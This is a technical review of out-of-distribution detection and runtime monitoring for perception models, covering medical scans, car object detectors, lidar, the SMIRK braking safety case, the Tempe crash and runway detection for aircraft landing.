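### Comparing a scan with training data that stays elsewhere

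DIsoN, short for Decentralized Isolation Networks, trains a small new classifier for every scan. Wagner and colleagues designed it for hospitals that cannot obtain a developer's training images because of privacy or commercial secrecy. It measures how hard it is to separate the new scan from the training images:

1. The developer takes the feature layers of the disease classifier, adds a last layer with a single output, and sends a copy to the hospital.
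2. The hospital trains its copy to output 1 for the new scan. The developer trains its own copy to output 0 for the training images.
3. The hospital sends back its weights $\theta_H$, and the developer combines them with its own weights $\theta_D$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,\theta_D + 0.2\,\theta_H$$

4. Both sides continue from the combined network. They stop when it has classified the scan correctly over five consecutive checks and also classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly.

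The detector score is the number of training rounds needed to separate a scan from the training images. A scan that resembles many of them takes more rounds, so a high score means the scan is familiar. If each side takes only one training step per round, averaging the model weights gives the same result as training on all the images in one place, provided the scan is given the corresponding weight there. Taking several steps per round reduces communication but makes the match only approximate.

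A network could also quickly separate any scan from the training images by memorising it. To prevent this, the method randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters both the scan and the training images as the network trains. On skin photographs, these alterations raised the AUROC by 13.7 points. The preferred version also compares a scan only with training images of the class that the disease classifier predicts for it.

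The table gives the AUROC for pacemakers in chest X-rays, rulers in skin photographs, text in breast ultrasound images and the tissue benchmark from OpenMIBOOD. CIDER and PALM retrain the classifier so that images of one class lie close together in feature space.

| Detector | Pacemakers | Rulers | Text | Tissue, near-OOD | Tissue, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 63.4% | 61.5% | 54.3% | 55.2% | 81.1% |
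| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 72.7% | 60.8% | 63.2% | 90.4% |
| ViM | 67.7% | 70.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% | 92.9% |
| CIDER | 77.7% | 83.4% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 86.5% |
| PALM | 69.9% | 76.2% | 59.6% | 64.5% | 99.4% |
| DIsoN | 83.9% | 88.0% | 66.6% | 69.0% | 98.3% |

DIsoN came first in every column except the last. Its AUROC averaged 79.5% over the three kinds of artefact, compared with 74.0% for CIDER.

DIsoN would still raise many false alarms. Its FPR95 averaged 56.2% across the three kinds of artefact, compared with 71.6% for CIDER. FPR95 here appears to mean the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, because the paper's values for tissue correspond to whole numbers of patches out of the 251 familiar ones, but not out of the 500 unfamiliar ones.

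DIsoN starts from the classifier's features but can change them while it learns to isolate a scan, so it could pick up a difference that the classifier ignored. The comparison does not include a nearest-neighbour detector, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from access to the training images and how much from training a new network for each scan.

Each scan takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes. That may be acceptable for a scan that waits hours for a radiologist, but the hospital also needs a connection to the developer for every scan. Keeping the images at the hospital does not guarantee privacy, because the hospital's weights come from training on one patient's image, and researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes reconstruct images from such updates.

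### Following an image as noise is added

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* describes a faster detector that needs neither a disease classifier nor labels. It uses a diffusion model to add noise to the image but skips the reconstruction.

The detector adds noise in five steps. At each step $t$, the model estimates the noise in the image, $\epsilon_t$. This estimate also indicates how to change the noisy image to make it more probable under the training data. The detector combines the estimates with their rate of change:

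$$s = \Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{5} \epsilon_t \Big\rVert + \Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{5} \frac{d\epsilon_t}{dt} \Big\rVert$$

The vertical bars stand for a measure of overall size. Suppose the estimates for a single pixel are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 in one image and 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 in another. Both sets add up to 5, so the first term is the same for both images. The second term differs because the estimates stay constant in one image and fall steadily in the other.

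The detector then compares $s$ with the values for a set of familiar images and flags the new image if $s$ is unusually low or high. This avoids the assumption, used with reconstruction error, that unfamiliar images always score higher.

The table gives the AUROC for a version that uses one diffusion model for all colour images and another for all greyscale images. "Left-out classes" are classes missing from the familiar data. In data sets with only two classes, healthy images are the familiar data and diseased images are the left-out class.

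| Familiar data | Left-out classes | Other types of medical image |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 89.6% | 95.6% |
| Skin lesions | 77.3% | 99.1% |
| Colon tissue | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Kidney tissue | 64.6% | 99.9% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia set | 86.8% | 100% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 set | 89.3% | 70.7% |

The new detector averages 83.3% for left-out classes. The strongest earlier method averages 79.8%, but over only the first four data sets, where the new detector averages 80.9%. On kidney tissue, the new detector is almost 19 points behind. Its 70.7% on the COVID-19 set is surprisingly low, because other types of image should be easy to recognise. Checking the image type before running the diffusion model would take little compute and could catch many of them.

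Detection performance depends heavily on the training images. A model trained on everyday photographs had an AUROC of 59.7% for left-out blood cells. One trained on blood cells reached 88.6%, and one trained on a larger set of colon tissue images reached 89.6%. Training on all the colour data sets together gave 77.5%. A clinic with few images of its own may therefore do better with a model trained on a large, consistent collection from a related field.

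The detector takes 55 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 940 for a diffusion detector that reconstructs the image. But the researchers shrank all images to 128 by 128 pixels, which could erase a tiny fracture or a small cluster of abnormal cells, so the results may not apply to diseases with only small signs.

### Image rejection in Thai clinics

All the test results above come from stored images. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses used a Google system in their daily work to look for retinal damage in people with diabetes.

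The system did not grade photographs that failed its quality check. During the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken properly, which made sharp, well-lit photographs harder to take. A patient whose images the system could not grade had to see a specialist, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. This could mean an extra journey and time off work. Slow internet connections added to the delays.

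A rejection rate per image can also understate the share of patients affected, because each patient has two eyes. If the system rejected 21% of images independently, 38% of patients with one photograph per eye would have at least one image rejected. The true share would probably be lower, since a dark room or small pupils usually affect both images.

The check may well have prevented some wrong diagnoses, but the study did not measure how many. It did show that a reasonable rule can disrupt care when the fallback is far away. A clinic should therefore test the detector with its own cameras and in its own rooms, and decide who will retake or read rejected images, before it sets a threshold.

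### Drift in hospital data

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines whether drift monitoring would have detected the arrival of COVID-19 in a hospital's chest X-rays. It compares methods that use the images, the classifier's outputs or both, and also simulates changes in the mix of patients. The paper concludes that tracking a classifier's performance alone is a poor way to detect drift, and that detection depends heavily on the number of images and on which patient characteristics change.

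The study was retrospective, so the researchers knew when the pandemic had begun and could compare images from before and after that date. A hospital would have to respond to alarms without knowing their cause and investigate the false ones too.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied drift in the records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model used data such as laboratory results, not images, to predict the risk of death. They found harmful shifts between types of hospital and during the pandemic, and reported that retraining the model after a drift alarm improved its predictions. This study was also retrospective, so no doctor acted on the alarms.

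Only the Thai study followed a system in use, and it had no comparison group without the quality check. None of the three studies shows that a monitor improves patients' health. A trial could compare missed diagnoses, delays and unnecessary referrals in clinics with and without a monitor.

### What medical device regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices plan how they will track a device's performance after it reaches the market, including the effects of changes in patients or input data. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not create legal duties by itself.

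A separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers planned updates. A manufacturer can describe which changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from new scanners, and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Drift monitoring could show when such an update is due. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect and respond to drift.

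In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that manufacturers should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining. Great Britain has had stricter rules on monitoring medical devices after sale since June 2025, but they are not specific to AI. European medical device law already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices in use. The AI Act's own monitoring duty for high-risk devices begins in 2028.

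These rules mostly concern a device's performance over time. A manufacturer could meet them by comparing a sample of the device's answers with doctors' diagnoses every few months, but this would not stop the device from diagnosing lung disease from a knee X-ray.

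## Monitoring perception in cars and aircraft

A chest X-ray classifier gives one answer for the whole image, and a monitor only has to accept or flag that answer. A car's camera system also has to find the objects in the image. It uses an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object and gives the box a class and a confidence score.

An object detector typically produces about 1,000 candidate boxes per image and discards those below a confidence threshold. During training, it learns to find the classes on its list and treat everything else as background. It may therefore draw a box around an unknown object, such as a sofa lying on the road, and label it a car, or it may draw no box at all. A monitor that scores boxes can catch the first error but not the second, because there is no box to score.

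Researchers count a box as correct if it overlaps enough with one that a person drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. The box would count as correct at the common threshold of 0.5, but not at the 0.7 that Dario and colleagues chose for finding runways.

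### Monitors that score boxes

Many post-hoc out-of-distribution methods for classifiers also work on the bounding boxes that an object detector predicts. The detector outputs logits for each box, and a monitor can compute the softmax confidence or the energy from them. Feature-based scores are harder to transfer because the network must have separate features for each object. YOLOv8, a widely used fast object detector, has no such features, so *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) could test only three output-based scores on it.

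Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), a method from 2022, was designed for object detectors from the start and changes how they train. It models the features of each known class as a Gaussian distribution and draws random points from the low-probability outer regions. These points stand in for unknown objects, and an extra loss term trains the network to give them different energy scores from real objects. Sampling points is much easier than generating realistic pictures of unknown objects, but the points can only vary in ways that the features already represent.

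SAFE, from 2023, leaves the object detector unchanged. For each bounding box, it collects features from a few of the detector's layers that react strongly to unusual input and passes them to a small additional network. This network is trained without pictures of unknown objects. Instead, it learns to distinguish ordinary training images from copies with adversarial noise added.

### Unknown objects without a box

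The benchmark introduced with VOS became the standard test for such monitors. Researchers train an object detector on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, or on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. They run it on photographs from COCO and OpenImages that should contain none of the training classes. Every box the detector draws on these photographs therefore counts as an error, and the AUROC measures how well the monitor separates these boxes from boxes on images like those in the training set.

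Montoya and colleagues found two faults in this procedure. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar photographs contain known classes, such as people in the background, or dining tables where only the spoons, glasses and food on them are labelled. The second fault, which is more serious for safety, is that the AUROC leaves out the many photographs that produce no box. The table gives their share.

| Object detector | Trained on Pascal VOC: OpenImages | Trained on Pascal VOC: COCO | Trained on BDD100K: OpenImages | Trained on BDD100K: COCO |
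|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.4% | 35.8% | 59.2% | 45.3% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | 24.1% | 32.6% | 53.7% | 40.4% |

For the driving network on OpenImages, the published scores are therefore based on about 40% of the photographs. A photograph with a box can hide the same problem. In one example from the paper, the network misses a group of camels and labels something else as a car. A monitor that flags the "car" gets full credit, although nothing in the system has detected the camels.

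A monitor can score well even when the system misses most unknown objects. Suppose a test contains 100 unknown objects, the object detector draws boxes around 10 of them, and the monitor flags 9 of those 10. The usual method counts only the boxed objects, so the monitor catches 90% of the errors, but the system has recognised only 9% of the unknown objects.

To measure this, Montoya and colleagues removed images that showed known classes, partly by hand, and added new images to some of the groups. They compared the results on this benchmark of 7,767 images with the labelled positions of the unknown objects. They borrowed three measures from open-set object detection, a neighbouring field that tries to find unknown objects directly. Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the system both finds and flags as unknown. Unknown precision is the share of boxes flagged as unknown that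 contain an unknown object. Average precision combines the two over a range of thresholds. The researchers also introduced normalised open-set error, the share of unknown objects that the system labels as a known class.

The images for the networks trained on Pascal VOC fall into near and far groups. A fox is near because "dog" is a known class, and a laptop is near because "television" is. The images for the driving networks are labeled "farther" because they resemble the training data least.

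On average, the monitors correctly identified about 14% of the unknown objects in the near group. In the farther group, monitors based on logits, alone or combined with features, identified about 3%, and those based only on features identified about 9%. The remaining objects either got no box or were labeled as a known class. Near objects were mislabeled this way more often, while farther ones usually got no box. The AUROC reflected little of this and showed no consistent trend from the near group to the farther one.

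Near-OOD images are the hardest for classifiers, but here the near objects were the easiest to find, probably because a fox looks enough like a dog for the detector to draw a box around it. The comparison with the farther group does not isolate the effect of similarity, because those images went to networks trained on driving scenes, which also found their own known classes less reliably than the Pascal VOC networks did. Removing every photograph with a car or a person must also have removed most street scenes. The 3% figure is therefore a reason for caution about the evaluation method, and a poor estimate of how often a car would miss an obstacle on a road.

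Unknown precision, one of the new measures, counts a box as a mistake if the monitor correctly flags an unknown object that nobody labelled. Results also depend on the confidence threshold for boxes. Lowering it would give the monitor more unknown objects to examine, but also more boxes that contain no object.

### Scoring every pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel without needing boxes. A monitor can then score every pixel, so the sofa on the road gets a score even if no box is drawn around it. The monitor may still score the sofa's pixels as ordinary road, but the benchmark will count that as a miss.

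*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main benchmarks for road scenes. Lost and Found contains photographs of small obstacles on the road. Fishyscapes inserts unfamiliar objects into street scenes from Cityscapes and adds a filtered selection from Lost and Found. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses real photographs of a wider variety of objects and measures success in more ways. StreetHazards comes from a driving simulator, which can place any object anywhere with matching light and shadow.

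Most methods for detecting unfamiliar objects in road scenes adapt ideas from image classification. Meta-OOD, a form of Outlier Exposure, pastes objects from COCO into Cityscapes scenes and trains the network to be as uncertain as possible about their pixels. This retraining can shift the boundaries between the known classes. Residual Pattern Learning avoids this by freezing the segmentation network and training only a small added module.

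In another group of methods, a second network generates a street scene from the predicted class map, and the monitor compares it with the original photograph. If the segmentation network labelled a sofa as road, the generated image shows road there, and the two images differ visibly. These methods need no examples of unknown objects, but a poorly generated image also differs from the photograph where nothing was mislabelled.

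False alarms are a particular problem when a monitor scores each pixel separately, because networks are uncertain along the edges of every object. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, and a distant obstacle might cover 900. If a monitor flags 95% of the obstacle's pixels and 1% of all the others, it marks 855 pixels correctly and about 21,000 wrongly, so only about 4% of the flagged pixels belong to the obstacle. To address this, Mask2Anomaly scores whole regions instead of individual pixels.

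### Laser scanners

Many automated vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and records the surroundings as a cloud of points. It works in the dark and captures an object's size and position directly. Yet Li and colleagues found relatively little research on detecting unfamiliar objects in lidar data and no benchmark designed for it.

Researchers have filled the gap with artificial test objects. An early study from 2022 inserted objects from other data sets and a simulator into real scans. Kösel and colleagues objected in 2024 that such objects can reflect the laser with the wrong intensity and lack the gaps that appear when one object stands in front of another. A monitor could score well by reacting to these flaws. Kösel and colleagues instead tested on real scans from the nuScenes collection and made outliers for training by resizing known objects. A later study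 on the same collection gave the monitor the correct position of every object, which again leaves out the objects that a system fails to find.

Lidar can be used to locate an object before classifying it. A system from 2024 first removes the ground points and groups the rest into clusters, so an unknown object can form a cluster even if it fits no class. It processes 76 scans a second on an ordinary graphics card. However, it is designed to find road users, and it uses the energy score to discard unfamiliar clusters. In a car, another component would have to treat the discarded clusters as obstacles.

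### Predicting that the network has missed a person

A monitor can also look for missed objects without locating them. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a second network to predict from an image whether YOLOv8 has missed anyone in it. They count an image as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses at least one person at IoU and confidence thresholds of 0.5. This approach follows the argument that monitors should catch errors rather than unfamiliarity as such.

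The method compares two descriptions of the same image. One comes from YOLOv8's hidden layers at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects. The other comes from DINO, a broadly trained vision model and the predecessor of DINOv2. Both models stay frozen. A trainable network combines the three scales, relates them to DINO's description and turns each description into a list of 64 numbers, $e_{\text{YOLO}}$ and $e_{\text{DINO}}$. The detector score is the cosine of the angle between them:

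$$s = \frac{e_{\text{YOLO}} \cdot e_{\text{DINO}}}{\lVert e_{\text{YOLO}} \rVert \, \lVert e_{\text{DINO}} \rVert}$$

Training pushes the score up for safe images and down for unsafe ones. The design should also produce an alarm by default. The cosine between two random lists of 64 numbers is typically within about 0.125 of zero, far below the 0.843 threshold for accepting an image. If an unfamiliar image made either description effectively random, the score would almost certainly fall below the threshold and trigger an alarm.

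Zimmermann and colleagues used 64,115 COCO photographs containing people as training data. They used a tenth of these to set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the safe images, and kept the same threshold for every test. They tested the method on 2,693 further photographs containing 10,777 people, and on COCO-O, which shows familiar objects as cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade items and tattoos, and in rain, snow or fog. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted.

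| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of the six COCO-O groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Gram matrices | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| Failure labels with DINO features only | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, standard OOD detectors were barely better than chance at separating safe from unsafe images, with AUROCs of 52.5% to 54.3%, compared with 92.9% for the new method. This would be expected if most undetected people are small, partly hidden or badly lit, rather than unfamiliar in any stronger sense.

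The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because it was trained on labelled failures and the OOD detectors were not. A fairer baseline is the model in the fifth row of the table, which was trained on the same labels but used only DINO's features, and it reached 69.1%. Replacing the cosine with an ordinary classification layer but keeping both sets of features gave 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining the two models and training on failures, and very little comes from the cosine.

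The figure rose from 64.3% to 84.5% because the monitor rejected images in which YOLOv8 had found few of the people, not because YOLOv8 found more. The paper does not give the share of images rejected, but the two percentages imply that at least 24% of the people were in images that the system would have handed to a fallback. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all the people in the test. Even if all of those were in accepted images, where it found 84.5% of the people, the accepted images would contain only 64.3/84.5, or 76%, of everyone. A car that handed over images in this way on every busy street would spend much of its time in fallback mode.

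The results on altered images also suggest that unfamiliar images do not raise an alarm by default. Among the COCO-O images that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 had missed about two thirds of the people on average. It found only 19.3% of the people in cartoons and 11.9% of those in tattoos, so evidently many unfamiliar images did not scramble the descriptions. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new visual domains as well, which contradicts the 34.2% in its results. Cartoons matter little for driving, but the gain in bad weather was also only about five percentage points.

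There are two further obstacles to using the method in a vehicle. YOLOv8 was trained on the same images that supplied the failure labels, so it probably misses fewer people in them than it would in new images. The monitor also has to run DINO on every image it checks, and the team has not measured the delay. They suggest checking only some frames. If the camera records ten frames a second and the monitor checks every fifth, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres between checks.

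### SMIRK, a pedestrian brake with a public safety case

Test scores for single components do not show how a monitor behaves inside a vehicle. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) gives a rare complete example, a pedestrian emergency braking system called SMIRK that runs in a driving simulator. The team published both the software and its safety case, which draws on 34 kinds of documented evidence.

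The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. The system works in this order:

1. Radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to a collision. If it is less than four seconds, about 78 metres at full speed, the next step begins.
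2. A YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds none, the process ends.
3. An autoencoder trained on familiar images judges whether the camera input is out of distribution.
4. A set of simple rules checks the result for physical sense. For instance, pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

The OOD detector comes after the pedestrian network, so it can cancel a braking decision but never start one. It implements a requirement to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. This is meant to guard against "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for a traffic cone or an animal that the network has mistaken for a person. Borg and colleagues rated this hazard as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, since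 the driver can still brake.

The OOD detector does not help meet the separate requirement on missed pedestrians, and it can cause the system to miss more of them. If the network recognises 93% of pedestrians, the target in the specification, and the OOD detector wrongly rejects 5% of those because of unusual clothes or lighting, the system would brake for only 88%. A developer who adds a monitor to prevent another hazard therefore has to measure its effect on missed pedestrians as well.

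The specification also sets separate requirements for single images and video. In single images, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In video, it must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one of five successive images, in 99% of such sequences. If misses in successive images were independent, a 7% miss rate would meet the video requirement in only 96% of sequences, and the network would need a miss rate of about 3% to reach 99%.

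Borg and colleagues chose boxes, cones, pyramids, spheres and cylinders from the simulator's catalogue as unfamiliar objects. These shapes are easy to tell from a person. A dog, a statue or an advertising figure would be a harder test. They list the limited validity of simulated negative examples among their main lessons. The safety case is therefore most useful as an example of how to connect a monitor to a hazard, a requirement and evidence.

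### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and it had one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the recorded data to reconstruct what the system had registered. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing how it classified her.

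| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
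| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded its previous positions. It also assumed that objects labelled "other" would stay where they were. None of the labels recorded for the woman was "pedestrian", and although she was walking steadily across the road, the system treated her as a new object each time her label changed.

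The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid it within its braking limits. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software was also not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash. The operator was supposed to step in, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

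An OOD monitor might have prevented this crash. A woman walking a bicycle may have been unusual in the training data, and the unstable labels are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. A check for consistency over time could have raised an alarm as early as 4.2 seconds before the impact, when the label changed for the second time. The car could still have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 50 metres away. Stopping from its speed of 20 metres per second would have taken about 42 metres, given that the system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by 5 m/s² each second.

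An alarm alone, however, would not have prevented the crash. The system already labelled objects it did not recognise as "other" and treated them as stationary, so a monitor that only applied this label more reliably could still have left the car driving on. The system would have had to keep tracking the object regardless of its label, allow for the possibility that an unknown object might move, and slow down in time. Handing control to the operator would also have failed, because she was not watching the road.

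Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it cannot avoid the collision. The NTSB also found that the company's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. It recommended that the US road safety regulator require developers to submit safety assessments of test vehicles. Submitting them was voluntary at the time.

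### Landing an aircraft by camera

In the runway experiment that Dario and colleagues published in April 2026, each of the three checks addresses a different source of danger. The operating-conditions check is for an aircraft outside its operational design domain, the image check is for unfamiliar images inside that domain, and the output check is for familiar images that the model still gets wrong. Dario and colleagues call the output check a monitor of model scope, where scope means all the inputs on which the model is correct.

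Hodge and colleagues give a road-traffic example of a model that fails on familiar input. A developer may choose the training settings with the best overall score and end up with a model that has not learned one particular sign.

The output check sorts the outputs for correct training boxes into groups and records the range of each group. The monitor rejects a new output that falls outside all of these ranges. If one group covers values from 1 to 3 and another from 7 to 9, the monitor rejects a value of 5, which a single range from 1 to 9 would accept.

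Like the monitors that score boxes on the road, the output check can miss errors in which the model draws no box. Each test image contained one runway, and the model's precision was 86.9% and its recall 78.1%. About 22 images in 100 therefore had no correct box (the paper's own count of wrong images is slightly lower, at 20.2%). The model drew only about 12 wrong boxes per 100 images, so roughly 10 of those 22 images had no box at all. The output check caught errors in just 4 images in 100, so it must have missed more than half of the images with no box.

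On uncorrupted images, adding the check of the image itself to the other two checks worked no better than rejecting the same number of extra images at random. The other two checks together rejected wrong predictions on 7.4% of all images and correct ones on 20.3%. Adding the image check raised these figures to 9.7% and 31.1%. Of the extra images it rejected, 17.6% had wrong predictions, the same share as among all the images that the other two checks had accepted.

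It did far more when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. The table gives the results at the strongest level of each corruption, as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Wrong predictions without a monitor | Images rejected by the image check | Wrong predictions accepted by the image check | Wrong predictions accepted by the output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5% | 100% | 0% | 40.1% |
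| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% | 0% | 48.6% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Frosted blur | 40.7% | 71.7% | 12.4% | 32.4% |
| Noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 76.9% |

Whether a monitor should reject an image depends on what the monitor is for. The image check rejected nearly all of the foggy images, although the model found the runway correctly in 70.7% of them. If the monitor is meant to catch the model's errors, most of these rejections were false alarms. But the operational design domain excludes fog, so the rejections were correct if the monitor is meant to detect images outside that domain.

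Dario and colleagues consider such high rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice. Whether they are acceptable depends on what the vehicle can do when the monitor rejects an image. A car can often slow down or stop, while an aircraft close to the ground has to continue under the pilot's control or climb away for another attempt. A monitor that rejects almost every image in fog would force that choice when the pilot may also see little.

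The model was trained only on synthetic images from Google Earth, so the researchers excluded the real landing footage in the test collection. The experiment therefore does not cover the shift from rendered runways to real ones, the most obvious change an installed system would face.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper with non-binding guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It applies an operational design domain to the machine-learning component itself, including limits on environment, place and time of day. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA also emphasises the need to monitor for out-of-distribution inputs and recommends that training data represent the specified domain.

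Developers still have to decide how to express the limits. Pilots and engineers naturally think in terms of position, speed and weather, and instruments can check at least the first two. But a vision model receives only pixels, and an aircraft can be within all its position limits while low sun washes out the runway. Dario and colleagues describe earlier work that translates limits for the aircraft into properties of the image, such as where the runway should appear and which markings should be visible. A monitor could check these properties, but it may need another vision model to find the markings, and that model can also fail on unfamiliar images.
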